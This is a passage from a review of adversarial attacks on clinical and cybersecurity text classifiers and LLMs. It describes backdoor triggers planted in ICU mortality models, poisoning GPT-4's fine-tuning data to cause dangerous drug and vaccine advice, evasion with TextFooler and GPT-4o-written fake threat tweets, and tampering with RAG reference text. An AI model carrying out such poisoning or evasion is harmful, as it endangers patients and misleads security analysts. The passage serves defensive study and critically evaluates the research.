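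Adversarial attacks usually leave the correct answer unchanged, but negation changes it, so the model fails if its own answer stays the same. Moradi and colleagues turned positive statements into negative ones and vice versa, then corrected the labels by hand. In one example, the first sentence says that a heart scan found a narrowed valve, and the altered second sentence says that the scan did not show narrowing. The model labelled the pair "neutral" instead of a contradiction. A classifier with this weakness might miss the difference between "hit her head" and "denies hitting head" even without an attacker.

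Moradi and colleagues also asked ten people with medical training to judge samples of the altered texts. For changes that should be harmless, such as typos and abbreviations, a majority found the meaning intact in 87% of cases. For deleted words, negation, new word order and synonyms, the figure was only 30%, and 40% of these texts no longer made sense to them. The researchers therefore checked this second group of texts by hand before using them, with 200 samples for each combination of change and dataset.

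### Near-perfect accuracy on lung-disease texts

Maulana, Basuki and Wardhana (2025), in *Exploiting vulnerabilities of machine learning models in medical text*, ran TextFooler on three classifiers that sort patients' descriptions of their symptoms into seven kinds of lung condition or "normal". All three were about 99.98% accurate on clean text. The BERT-type model was the easiest to fool. The abstract gives the attack's success rate on it as 76.8%, but the results table gives 85.4%, which matches the fall in accuracy from 99.97% to 14.6%. The success rate was about 28% on a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, and 5% on a combination of several older methods. When they let a BERT model suggest the replacement words, the success rate on the BERT-type classifier fell to 35.5%.

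Even logistic regression, one of the simplest methods available, classified patients' own accounts of their symptoms with 99.98% accuracy. This is suspicious because different lung diseases cause many of the same symptoms. Maulana and colleagues themselves call such accuracy "unrealistic" and mention overfitting and data leakage, in which information from the test texts gets into the training data.

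The texts support the suspicion, as they are full of rare words that make no sense in context, such as "gastrolobium", the name of a plant. The four misclassified texts printed in the paper all repeat "I can't breathe" five or six times, with different rare words scattered through each, although two have one label and two have another. Someone seems to have enlarged the dataset by inserting random words into a smaller number of original texts. A random split would then put versions of the same original into both the training and test data, and a model could score almost perfectly by recognising the original.

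If so, the attack success rate mainly measures how many words TextFooler has to replace before the model misclassifies a text it has memorised, so it is a poor guide to how a classifier would behave on notes about new patients. The altered texts are also rough. In one, "I feel very tired" became "I smell much weary" and "mucus" became "pus". The model's prediction changed from obstructive disease to infectious disease, which is not obviously wrong for a patient who coughs up pus.

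### Backdoors and poisoned training data

Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLM*, planted a backdoor in models that use notes from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Each layer of these transformer models runs several attention operations in parallel, known as heads. The researchers put a short, meaningless trigger into mislabelled training notes and added a term to the loss that pushed some randomly chosen heads to concentrate on the trigger, while the other heads worked normally.

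Lyu and colleagues tested four BERT-type models on 3,107 hospital stays from MIMIC-III. With the trigger in the note, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer in 88% to 91% of cases. Without it, they did about as well as models with no backdoor, as measured by the AUC, the probability that a patient who died got a higher risk score than one who survived. With the backdoor, the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.76 for BERT, stayed at 0.79 for ClinicalBERT and rose from 0.83 to 0.86 for BioRoBERTa.

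The success rate counts every note with a trigger that gets the chosen label, including notes the model would have misclassified without the trigger. About 88% of the patients in the test survived, and ClinicalBERT with a backdoor was right on 89% to 90% of clean notes, barely better than a program that always predicts survival. The model probably missed many deaths even without a trigger, so ordinary error may account for part of the attack's 90% success rate in turning "death" into "alive".

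The attack in the opposite direction provides better evidence. Given its clean accuracy, the model could have wrongly predicted death for at most 12% of the survivors without the trigger. With the trigger, it predicted death in 90% of cases, too often for ordinary error to explain.

An attacker would need to control the training process to repeat this, as a vendor or the publisher of a ready-made model does. Adding a few false notes to a hospital's archive would not add the special loss term. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a related experiment that poisons only the training examples. It targets BioGPT, a text-generating model fine-tuned on notes about breast cancer, and uses clinical terms with no special connection to the disease as triggers. The poisoned model answered questions about treatment and side effects, so the experiment did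 not test classification.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) poisoned the fine-tuning data of GPT-4 and several open models. GPT-4 recommended a COVID-19 vaccine for 99.5% of patients after fine-tuning on clean data and for 2.5% after the same process on poisoned data. Recommendations of dangerous drug combinations rose from 1% to 77%. GPT-4's scores on three sets of medical questions hardly changed, so a general test of medical knowledge would not have exposed the tampering.

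This kind of poisoning needs a large share of false examples, and its effect grew steadily as Yang and colleagues added more. It also made the weights added during fine-tuning unusually large, which can be a sign of the attack. Shrinking the largest of these weights in a poisoned Llama 2 model cut the attack's success rate from 52% to 25% on the task of recommending unnecessary X-rays. This helped less on the tasks where the attack had worked best.

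### Are newer models sturdier?

Yang and colleagues also attacked the LLMs by changing the instruction in the prompt to tell the model to give harmful advice, while leaving the patients' notes unchanged. GPT-4's vaccine recommendations fell from 100% to 4%. Someone who writes a note can't change the instruction, so this experiment shows what a malicious operator could do, and any LLM that follows its instructions is bound to be vulnerable. PMC-Llama, a medical model, was more resistant on most tasks, but Yang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent failure to understand the prompt.

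A more recent study changed the patient's words. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, which deals mostly with X-ray images, wrote 20 short cases in standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and English with Yoruba influences. They asked two LLMs to label each case as COVID-19, another pneumonia or normal:

| | Standard English | Nigerian Pidgin | Yoruba-inflected English |
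|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 80% | 65% | 60% |
| NatLAS (built for Nigerian languages) | 85% | 55% | 75% |

All three versions were meant to describe the same symptoms, and none was written to mislead the models. NatLAS gave different answers in Pidgin and standard English for half of the cases. Its 55% score matches what a program would get by always answering "COVID-19", the correct label in 11 of the 20 cases.

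With only 20 cases, each one is worth 5 percentage points. Llama's drop in Pidgin comes from three changed answers, all for the worse. If the language made no difference and each change was as likely to help as to hurt, all three would hurt one time in eight. The result is weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason to run a larger test, especially for hospitals that want an LLM to sort patients' messages.

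These experiments do not show that newer models are more resistant to attack. Yang and colleagues found GPT models more resistant to poisoned data than Llama 2, but within the Llama 2 family, a model ten times larger was no more resistant than the small one. All of those models are now old, and the Llama model in the 2026 study is a small one from 2024. LLMs are trained on far more misspellings and abbreviations than a CNN with a fixed vocabulary, so typos probably harm them less, but neither LLM study tested this. Neither study repeated the negation test, and a good score on clean notes does not show that a model would pass it.

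### The experiments side by side

| Study | Target and text | Attacker's access | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raja and Tuwani, 2020 | CNN, discharge summaries | White-box | Up to 30 typos | Top-5 precision from 0.62 to 0.377 |
| Moradi and Samwald, 2021 | Four BERT-type models, mostly abstracts | Both | Characters or words, within limits on meaning | Average drops of 21.0 and 18.9 points; retraining regained 11.3 |
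| Moradi and colleagues, 2021 | Three language models, clinical sentences and trial abstracts | None needed | One to four random changes | Drops of 4 to 15 points |
| Fatehi and colleagues, 2023 | CNN, pathology reports | Black-box | Three added words | Micro F1 from 0.962 to 0.234; 0.954 with a filter |
| Lyu and colleagues, 2024 | Four BERT-type models, intensive care notes | Control of training | Hidden trigger | 88–91% success, AUC almost unchanged |
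| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 and open LLMs, patient notes | Control of the prompt or the fine-tuning data | Instruction or training examples | Vaccine advice from 100% to 4% (prompt) |
| Maulana and colleagues, 2025 | BERT-type and older models, symptom descriptions | Black-box | Words, within limits on similarity | 85% success on BERT, but doubtful data |
| Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026 | Two LLMs, 20 invented cases | None needed | Dialect | Accuracy 10 to 30 points lower |

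Five of the eight studies use text from MIMIC-III, so much of the evidence comes from one hospital's intensive care notes. ClinicalBERT was also pretrained on these notes, so it may appear more robust in these studies than it would on other text.

The table also has no experiment on money, the most plausible motive. Raja and Tuwani came closest, but they counted the loss of any code as a success. To test the billing threat, researchers would have to reword summaries truthfully, aim for a particular higher-paying code, and ask a professional coder whether the facts support that code.

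All eight studies tested models without the checks that surround them in practice. For example, three added words that fool one CNN might not change the result of the six-model vote used in British Columbia. But those six models learned the same task, so they may share weaknesses, and an attack that fools one could fool most of them.

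## Experiments on security text classifiers

The clinical experiments stop at the model's label, but Shafee and colleagues also studied what can happen afterwards in a security team. A text that fools the classifier reaches an analyst, and if the analyst accepts it, it can become training data for the same classifier. They tested three attacks on this process: evasion, flooding and poisoning. Smaller studies have tested whether experts recognise fabricated reports, how well software matches reports to ATT&CK techniques, and how an LLM's advice changes when someone alters the text it uses.

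### From the filter to the training data

Shafee and colleagues surveyed published systems that extract CTI from public text and combined them into one pipeline with five stages:

| Stage | What happens there | What a fabricated text can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Software gathers posts, blogs, vendors' reports and database entries | Enter alongside genuine texts |
| AI-based analysis | A classifier keeps the security-related texts, and other models pick out products, flaws and methods of attack | Get the label "security-related" |
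| Monitoring and validation | The texts appear on a dashboard, and an analyst confirms or rejects them | Take up the analyst's time |
| Threat scoring | Each threat gets a severity and a priority | Move ahead of a genuine threat |
| Actionability | The team acts on the threats, searches them later and returns confirmed texts to the training data | Teach the classifier that such texts are security-related |

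Suppose someone posts a warning about an invented flaw in the Norvane gateway. If the classifier passes it and a busy analyst confirms it, the team may spend an afternoon on it. The post then joins the training data as a correct example, so the next version of the classifier is more likely to pass similar posts.

The opposite error would occur if the classifier labeled the genuine Norvane bulletin as unrelated to security. The pipeline would drop the bulletin at the second stage, so no analyst would see it or correct its label, and it would never reach the training data. Analysts' corrections can reduce a classifier's false alarms, but they can't reduce its misses unless someone discovers them in another way.

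This pipeline is a composite of research systems, and a real team may work differently. The experiments cover only the classifier and its retraining. They don't measure whether fabricated texts changed a team's priorities or delayed its response to a genuine threat.

### Evasion

The main target is a CNN from 2020 that labels tweets as security-related or not. Two of the study's three authors had helped build it. Dionísio, Alves and colleagues (2019) describe its predecessor in *Cyberthreat Detection from Twitter using Deep Neural Networks*. The predecessor uses max pooling, like the CNN that coded discharge summaries, so a single phrase can decide the label. They trained it on tweets about the computer systems of three companies and tested it on tweets from a later month, some from accounts not in the training data. It found 94% of the relevant tweets and rejected 91% of the irrelevant ones.

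The attack was meant to make the 2020 classifier flag texts unrelated to security. Shafee and colleagues started with 11,074 real security tweets. A separate model picked out the three most important words in each tweet. GPT-4o then kept those words and rewrote the rest, so that the text still looked like a security message but was about something else. In one example, a real warning about a flaw in a program called Apache MINA, with a CVE number and a severity of 10 out of 10, became an announcement of a system upgrade, with a similar number and a "performance rating" of 10 out of 10.

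This attack reverses the formal test for an adversarial example. The correct label changes from security-related (1) to unrelated (0), and the attack succeeds if the model still answers 1:

$$c(x)=1,\qquad c(x')=0,\qquad f(x')=1$$

The clinical models that kept their answer after a sentence was negated failed in the same way. The new text doesn't need to stay close in meaning to the original, and the average cosine similarity between the two was only 0.62.

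Shafee and colleagues also gave the fabricated texts to GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini and asked whether they were security-related. They then repeated the experiment with 2,000 passages from AnnoCTR, a collection of 400 threat reports from 2020 to 2024. The table gives the share of fabricated texts that each classifier wrongly labelled as security-related:

| Classifier | Tweets, first prompt | Tweets, final prompt | Report passages | Longer report passages only |
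|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN from 2020 | 87% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 75% | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 68% | 74% | 69% |

The CNN's training tweets date from 2016 to 2018, but it did just as badly on texts modelled on newer reports. Max pooling would help explain this. The attack preserves the words that matter most to one model, and if the CNN's filters respond to the same words, the rest of the text hardly affects the result. The two GPT models, which can take the whole text into account, did better but still accepted most of the fabricated texts. GPT-4o even accepted most of the texts it had written itself under instructions to leave security out.

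Length made little difference, but the longer passages have only 256 to 1,000 characters. The longest is about 150 words, while a full threat report can run to many pages. Shafee and colleagues expect long fabrications to be harder to detect in some ways, because they have room for convincing detail, and easier in others, because an LLM may contradict itself. Their experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

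### How much the 97% depends on the design

The 97% false-positive rate is hard to interpret because the study doesn't report the rate on ordinary texts. The model's 2019 predecessor wrongly flagged 9% of irrelevant tweets. If the 2020 model is similar, the attack caused nearly all of its errors. There is no comparable figure for the GPT models, which may also flag some harmless tweets that mention software.

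Shafee and colleagues revised their prompt over five rounds, checking each time how many texts got past the CNN and aiming for more than 80%. An outsider would need the model's answers, or a good substitute model, to do the same. This requirement matters little for the CNN, since texts from the first prompt already got past it 87% of the time. Against GPT-4o, the final texts succeeded 24 percentage points more often than the first ones, even though the revisions targeted the CNN. An attacker without feedback might therefore fool GPT-4o only about half the time.

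People also filtered the texts. Three analysts divided the 11,074 texts among themselves and rejected 1,340 that didn't look enough like security messages. The CNN then wrongly flagged 9,402 of the remaining 9,734, which gives the 97%. If the rejected texts count as failed attacks, the success rate is

$$\frac{9{,}402}{11{,}074}=85\%$$

The lower figure is more useful for estimating an attacker's effort, because an attacker without analysts would have to send the poor texts as well. It may still understate the classifier's vulnerability, since the CNN would probably have flagged some of the rejected texts. If it had flagged all of them, the rate for all 11,074 texts would again be 97%. Counting the rejected texts as failed attacks would lower GPT-4o's 75% to about 66%, assuming it received the same set.

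The filter creates a second problem, because the analysts judged only whether a text resembled a security message. Early versions of the prompt often left real security content in the text, which would easily pass this check. If the classifier then flagged the text, the study would count a correct answer as a successful attack. Shafee and colleagues describe no separate check that the final texts were unrelated to security. They based the "correct" label on their instruction to the LLM, whereas Mondal asked experts to label the altered medical sentences.

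This also makes the GPT results harder to interpret. An LLM may reasonably classify a text with a CVE-like number and several technical terms as "security-related" if it hasn't been given a definition of the label. The analysts kept these texts because they looked like security messages. It would be better to ask both the analysts and the models whether the text reports a threat that somebody should act on.

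One further result is so extreme that it needs an explanation. Shafee and colleagues mixed 11,074 genuine security texts with 5,000 ordinary texts and 5,000 fabricated ones, and the CNN's AUC was 0.523, so a genuine security text outscored one of the others barely more often than by chance. Since half of the others were ordinary and half fabricated, the result is the average of two separate probabilities:

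$$0.523=\tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{ordinary}}+\tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{fabricated}}$$

If the CNN still ranked genuine texts above ordinary ones 95% of the time, it must have ranked them above fabricated ones only about 10% of the time. It would then usually have scored the fabricated texts as more like security messages than the genuine ones. This could have happened because GPT-4o kept the key words and may have removed clutter, but the test may also contain an error. The study doesn't report the two probabilities separately.

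The predecessor reads tweets only from accounts the team has chosen and discards any that don't mention the team's own products, so a stranger's fabricated tweet would never reach its classifier. Shafee and colleagues deliberately study a pipeline that accepts unverified sources. Their results therefore apply to teams that have given up this protection to hear about threats earlier.

### Flooding

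An attacker could flood the analysts with three kinds of text, which Shafee and colleagues tested on the CNN:

| Text | Number | Labelled security-related | Is that label correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated text without security content | 9,734 | 97% | No |
| Paraphrase of a real warning | 110,740 | 88% | Yes |
| Real warning with names or version numbers swapped | 23,547 | 82% | Yes for the topic, but the facts may be false |

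GPT-3.5 Turbo, an LLM, wrote ten paraphrases of each genuine tweet. For the third group, a program replaced products, organisations, types of attack or version numbers with others of the same kind from the dataset. A warning about one company's server might become a warning about another's, which would falsify the tweet, though it would still read like a security message.

The classifier was correct to pass a paraphrase, because the text still described a real threat. But a dashboard with ten versions of every warning would still be a nuisance, and a more accurate classifier would let even more of them through. Paraphrases can therefore flood the dashboard without evading the classifier. Shafee and colleagues call successful evasion a prerequisite for flooding, but that applies only to the texts without security content.

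The CNN missed 12% of the paraphrases, but the paraphrasing probably didn't cause all of these misses. The study doesn't report how many of the original tweets the CNN missed, though two other figures suggest a baseline of 6% to 7%. The 2019 predecessor missed 6% of relevant tweets, and the 2020 model missed about 7% after the first round of the poisoning experiment, when its training data contained only 500 false examples. If this baseline is right, paraphrasing added 5 to 6 percentage points to the miss rate. Swapping names and numbers had a larger effect, raising the miss rate to 18%, perhaps because it produced combinations of products and versions that never occur in real warnings.

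Even a small effect could help a software maker that wants its own flaw to go unnoticed, because it can write several versions of a bulletin and publish one that the classifier misses. If every paraphrase had an independent 11.6% chance of escaping, at least one of ten would escape 71% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some warnings are hard for the classifier in any wording and the misses likely cluster on those. The maker would also need a copy of the classifier, or a substitute, to find out which version to publish.

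### Poisoning

The poisoning experiment uses the 9,402 fabricated texts that the CNN had wrongly flagged. Shafee and colleagues added them to the training data in seven rounds, always with the false label "security-related", and retrained the classifier after each round. The third column of the table is calculated on the assumption that all 11,074 genuine security tweets were in the training data:

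| Round | Fabricated texts so far | Share of "security-related" training labels that are false | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 4% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.935 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 12% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.920 |
| 3 | 4,500 | 29% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 35% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.860 |
| 5 | 7,242 | 40% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.783 |
| 6 | 8,734 | 44% | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.696 |
| 7 | 9,402 | 46% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.573 |

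F1 fell from 0.935 to 0.573 only after the data contained nearly as many fabricated texts as genuine warnings. With 4,500 fabricated texts, more than a quarter of the positive labels were false, and F1 was still above 0.90. An attacker would have to keep going for a long time to cause the largest declines, and would have to get every text past both the classifier and an analyst. Vassilev and colleagues' point about ordinary performance measures applies here too, since a team that regularly tested its classifier on reliable examples would probably notice the decline long before the seventh round.

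The analysts' check in this experiment was also unusually easy to pass. Shafee and colleagues had no separate group to validate the alerts, so they reused the judgements of the three analysts who had screened the texts. Those analysts knew that the texts were fabricated and had judged only whether they resembled security messages. Any text that did was counted as an alert confirmed by an analyst. In a real team, an analyst would ask whether the threat exists and whether it affects the organisation, and many of these texts don't describe a threat at all. Shafee and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement could introduce bias.

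It is also hard to explain why the classifier failed this way. It had already labelled all 9,402 texts as security-related, so the false labels matched its own answers, and retraining on them might have been expected to change little or to produce more false alarms. False alarms rose from 638 to 2,373, but misses rose much more, from 734 to 5,537, which was about half of the genuine warnings. Shafee and colleagues attribute this to a gradual shift in the boundary between the two classes, but that doesn't explain why adding only texts labelled security-related would make the classifier label more genuine warnings as unrelated.

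The damage doesn't closely track the number of added texts either. The 3,000 texts of the third round lowered the F1 by 0.015, while the last 668 lowered it by 0.12. The training data may have reached a tipping point, or retraining results may vary a lot between runs. Repeating the experiment would help distinguish these explanations. Shafee and colleagues report three runs for evasion with the final prompt, but only one result per round for poisoning.

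The table has no row for the classifier before poisoning, so the effect of the first round is unknown. The published counts also contradict the rates in the fifth round, where 750 misses would imply a recall of about 0.93 instead of the reported 0.77. In most of the other rounds, the counts fit a test on roughly 11,000 genuine security tweets, about the number in the whole dataset. Unless Shafee and colleagues used cross-validation, which tests a model on each part of the data after training it on the rest, the classifier was probably trained on many of its test tweets.

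The experiment shows that a classifier can get worse when it is retrained on its own mistakes, but it is a poor guide to how quickly this would happen in a working SOC. It also doesn't test a more selective attack, in which someone tries to hide warnings about a single product. That attack would need far fewer texts and might barely change the overall F1.

### Can experts tell the difference?

The pipeline relies on analysts to stop what the classifier misses. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) tested people in that role more directly by asking them to decide which texts were true. The researchers fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports about attacker groups. They then gave the model the first sentence of a genuine text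 and had it write the rest.

Ten security professionals, with 15 years of experience on average, each judged 28 genuine and 28 fabricated texts. No participant saw both a genuine text and its fabricated counterpart. Together they made 560 judgements:

| | Judged true | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine text | 206 | 74 |
| Fabricated text | 220 | 60 |

The professionals accepted 79% of the fabricated texts and 74% of the genuine ones. They were right in 266 of 560 cases (47.5%), about the same as chance. The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, but that figure seems to include only the 206 genuine texts the professionals accepted and omit the 60 fabricated ones they rejected.

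The participants couldn't use a search engine or any other source, which made the test harder than their normal work. A few minutes of checking would have exposed some of the fabrications. For example, one text describes APT41, a group that works for the Chinese state, as Russian, and another gives the wrong version number and the wrong kind of flaw for a website plugin. The result therefore applies to analysts who have only the text or no time to check it.

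The fabricated texts that the professionals caught tended to contain more language errors. Current LLMs make far fewer such errors than GPT-2 did, so fabricated texts would probably be even harder to detect by their wording today. The professionals also rejected 74 genuine texts. If analysts become more suspicious because of fabricated reports, they will discard more real warnings too, which may benefit the attacker even if the analysts accept no fabricated texts.

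Ranade and colleagues then fed fabricated text into a program that builds a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. One text was about the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers got into many organisations through network monitoring software. The program extracted the false claim that the attackers had relied on a user clicking an icon. When the researchers searched the database for attacks that had used this method, the results included the SolarWinds hack. They present this as a worked example and report no success rate, but it shows how a false claim can outlast the text that introduced it. An analyst who queries the database months later sees the claim next to genuine ones and may have no reason to look for its source.

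### Tools that match reports to techniques

Classifiers that map text to ATT&CK techniques have a harder task than a relevance filter, because they must choose among many labels. Santagati (2024), in *VICTIM*, a master's thesis at the University of Padua, tested five open-source tools of this kind, including TRAM. He first read 50 threat reports and recorded every technique he could find in them, then compared the tools' output with his list. The last column of the table is explained below:

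| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | "Success rate" with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackKG | 0.197 | 0.238 | 0.198 | 76% |
| LADDER | 0.160 | 0.154 | 0.145 | 85% |
| rcATT | 0.231 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 85% |
| TRAM | 0.371 | 0.370 | 0.342 | 63% |
| TTPHunter | 0.453 | 0.294 | 0.325 | 71% |

These scores come from unaltered reports. Every tool missed most of the techniques that Santagati found in them. Even TRAM, which had the best F1, missed almost two thirds, and more than half of its suggestions were wrong. Santagati thinks the scores are low partly because he also recorded techniques that a report only hints at. The tools may do better by a less demanding standard.

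Santagati attacked the tools in several ways. Some attacks replaced characters in the reports or inserted characters that a reader can't see. Others retrained the tools on mislabelled reports or planted a backdoor. He measured the attacks with this formula:

$$\text{success rate}=1-\frac{\text{techniques correctly found after the attack}}{\text{all techniques in the reports}}$$

The fraction is the tool's recall after the attack, so every technique that the tool would have missed without the attack also counts as a success for the attacker. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for the unaltered reports. An attack on TRAM that had no effect would have a success rate of about 63%, although the thesis states that such an attack would score 0%.

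Suppose TRAM finds 37 of 100 techniques and an attack hides 7 of those 37. The usual attack success rate is 7 out of 37, or 19%, but the thesis's formula gives 70% because it also counts the 63 techniques that TRAM missed before the attack. Santagati concludes that these tools need defences that can adapt to new attacks. The tools' scores on unaltered text suggest a more immediate problem, which is that an attacker can often keep a technique out of a report's labels without changing any of the text.

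### Altered text and LLM advice

LLMs in a security operations centre (SOC) also write explanations and recommend responses, so an attack can make an answer worse without changing a label. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found that text that attackers wrote into security logs could mislead a small LLM during triage, and that simple defences lowered the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%.

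Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta (2025), in *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, altered a reference text instead of the incoming data. Their system protects networks of connected devices such as cameras and sensors. A conventional classifier first identifies the type of attack from network traffic measurements. The system then uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it looks up a short description of that attack and the details of the device that will run the defence, and adds both to the prompt. Finally, ChatGPT-5 Thinking explains the attack and recommends countermeasures.

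The researchers had no access to ChatGPT-5's parameters, so they used a BERT model as a substitute. They trained it to recognise 18 types of attack from paraphrased descriptions, and it labelled 97% of the test descriptions correctly. They then ran TextFooler on the original descriptions until BERT misclassified them, and added the altered versions to the reference collection.

Changing five words made BERT mislabel a description of port scanning as vulnerability scanning. In port scanning, an attacker checks which of a computer's ports (numbered entry points for its programs) are open. The altered description replaced "ports" with "interfaces". ChatGPT-5 still identified the suspicious traffic, but its explanation focused on exposed interfaces, and it no longer recommended a tool designed to detect port scans. Ikbarieh and colleagues lowered ChatGPT-5's score from 10 to 8 out of 10.

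They scored the answers for all types of attack in two collections of network data, and eight LLMs scored them as well:

| Network data | Scorer | Original description | Altered description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | Researchers | 9.73 | 8.69 | −1.04 |
| Edge-IIoTset | LLMs | 9.85 | 9.23 | −0.62 |
| CICIoT2023 | Researchers | 9.67 | 8.43 | −1.24 |
| CICIoT2023 | LLMs | 9.69 | 8.62 | −1.07 |

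Ikbarieh and colleagues call the effect measurable but limited. One likely reason is that the prompt still named the attack correctly, because the conventional classifier had identified it from the traffic rather than the description. ChatGPT-5 could therefore draw on information about port scanning from its training data. The effect might be larger for a new kind of attack absent from that data, because the description would then be the model's main source of information.

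Some of the difference may also come from the scoring. The researchers knew what result the attack was supposed to produce, and they don't report scoring the answers blind. Their template for the LLM judges puts the answer based on the original description first, and LLM judges can favour an answer because of its position. The study also has no comparison with descriptions that were randomly reworded or badly written, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from TextFooler's choice of words and how much from giving the model a less accurate description.

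The researchers say the changes preserve the meaning, but a port and an interface are different things in networking. The altered description describes port scanning less accurately, so some loss of accuracy in the answer is to be expected. The researchers also call the attack data poisoning, although the altered text did not change ChatGPT-5's parameters. Restoring the original descriptions would undo the damage at once, whereas Shafee and colleagues' classifier would need retraining on clean data.

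The attacker would also have to change the reference collection. In this system, the defenders write the descriptions themselves, so the attacker would need an accomplice on the team or access to its computers. A collection that imports descriptions from public websites would be easier to tamper with and would expose the LLM to the same unverified sources as the tweet classifier.

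## Why these sectors need more than high average accuracy

A classifier's error rate on a test set tells a hospital or a security team roughly how many wrong labels to expect from similar texts. It doesn't tell them what will happen to a text whose author wants a wrong label. The argument for demanding more than high accuracy in these two sectors has five steps:

1. A wrong label can cost a life, a large sum of money or a breach of an organisation's systems.
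2. People decide how far to trust a classifier by its stated error rate.
3. That rate predicts future errors only if errors fall by chance, which means that nobody picks or alters texts with the classifier's weaknesses in mind.
4. An attacker chooses where the errors fall.
5. High accuracy on clean texts therefore doesn't show that a classifier is reliable enough.

If the fall classifier misses the nurse's note, the safety team won't follow up a patient who may be bleeding. If a relevance filter misses the Norvane bulletin, the gateway may stay open to intruders. Most errors do much less harm than these, but accuracy counts them all equally. Vassilev and colleagues treat risk as depending on both how far an event threatens an organisation and how severe the outcome would be, and accuracy measures neither.

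Organisations build their routines around a model's stated accuracy. SEER lets a model code reports without a human coder only if it is at least 97% accurate, and Kentucky's specialists never see the reports their model rejects. A doctor may likewise rely on a single score. As Eniolade explains, when a model gives patients a 70% risk of death, the prediction should prove correct for roughly 70% of them.

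Errors on clean texts aren't completely random, since a model may do worse on rare tumours or on another state's reports. But if future texts resemble the test texts, the average stays about the same. Let D be the stream of texts that the test represents, and let A(x) be all the versions of a text x that an attacker could submit without changing its correct label, including x itself. The error rates without and with an attacker are then

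$$R_{\text{clean}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq c(x)\}\big],\qquad R_{\text{attacked}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq c(x)\}\Big]$$

A classifier's error rate under attack can't be lower than its error rate on clean text, but it can be as high as 100%, even if the clean rate is only 2%. Gidatkar and colleagues recommend training models to keep both error rates low while limiting the computation required.

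People often tolerate classifier errors because important events usually leave more than one text behind, but this reasoning also assumes that errors occur by chance. If an intrusion triggers three alerts and the classifier misses 5% of alerts independently, it misses all three in only one intrusion out of 8,000. But an intruder who has found file names that the classifier treats as harmless can use them every time, so three alerts give little more protection than one.

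The argument shows only that clean accuracy can't establish whether a particular classifier is reliable. Where nobody has a reason to tamper with the text, as seems to be the case at the Kentucky registry, users may need no evidence beyond an error rate measured on local reports.

### A flood of fabricated warnings

Suppose that a security team's relevance filter reads 10,000 items a day, of which 100 are relevant. It has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 1% of the irrelevant items, so its precision is

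$$\frac{95}{95+0.01\times 9{,}900}=\frac{95}{194}=49\%$$

Half of the flags are false because irrelevant items outnumber relevant ones by 99 to 1. The filter is still useful because the team's analysts can read 200 flags a day, so they get through all 194 and find 95 of the 100 relevant items.

An attacker then adds 500 fabricated items, and the filter flags 97% of them, the rate that Shafee and colleagues measured for their tweet classifier. The analysts can still read only 200 flags, and they take them in random order:

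| | Ordinary day | Day of the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| True flags | 95 | 95 |
| False flags | 99 | 584 |
| Recall of the filter | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy of the filter | 99.0% | 94.4% |
| Precision of the filter | 49% | 14% |
| Relevant items that analysts find | 95 | about 28 |

The last figure is 95 × 200/679, because the analysts read 200 of 679 flags. If the attacker wants to hide one particular warning, the chance that an analyst reads it has dropped from 95% to 28%, even though the filter's recall hasn't changed and its 94.4% accuracy might not alarm anyone. Vassilev and colleagues class evasion as a violation of a model's integrity, meaning that the model produces wrong outputs. Here the wrong outputs cause harm by using up the analysts' time.

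Even if the filter flagged only 51% of the fabricated items, as GPT-4o did with the texts from Shafee and colleagues' first prompt, the analysts would find only about 42 of the 95. At the 97% rate, the attacker would need 212 items instead of 500 to halve the number of relevant items that the analysts find, because the team was already working close to its limit. A team that could read 400 flags a day would find about 56 of the 95 if the attacker sent all 500 items.

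The assumption of random order matters more. If the analysts started with the highest scores and genuine warnings scored higher than fabricated ones, they would lose far less. But Shafee and colleagues' results suggest that their classifier scored fabricated texts above genuine ones. The analysts might also notice that hundreds of items resemble one another and dismiss them together, which would end the flood quickly.

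### Fifty hidden notes

In the clinical case, the attack affects few texts but makes the classifier miss most of them. Suppose a hospital's wards write 1,000 urgent notes in a year, and its classifier catches 98% of them. The hospital penalises wards with many urgent incidents, so the staff of one ward, which writes 50 of these notes, word theirs truthfully but in ways that the classifier tends to miss. The classifier then misses 77% of the ward's notes that it would otherwise have caught.

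Let r be the recall without an attack, s the attack success rate and a the share of urgent notes that the attacker controls. Then

$$\text{recall on the attacked notes}=r(1-s),\qquad \text{recall on all notes}=r(1-as)$$

With r = 0.98, s = 0.77 and a = 0.05, recall on the ward's notes falls to 23%, while recall on all notes falls only to 94%. Of the ward's 50 urgent notes, the classifier misses about 39 instead of one.

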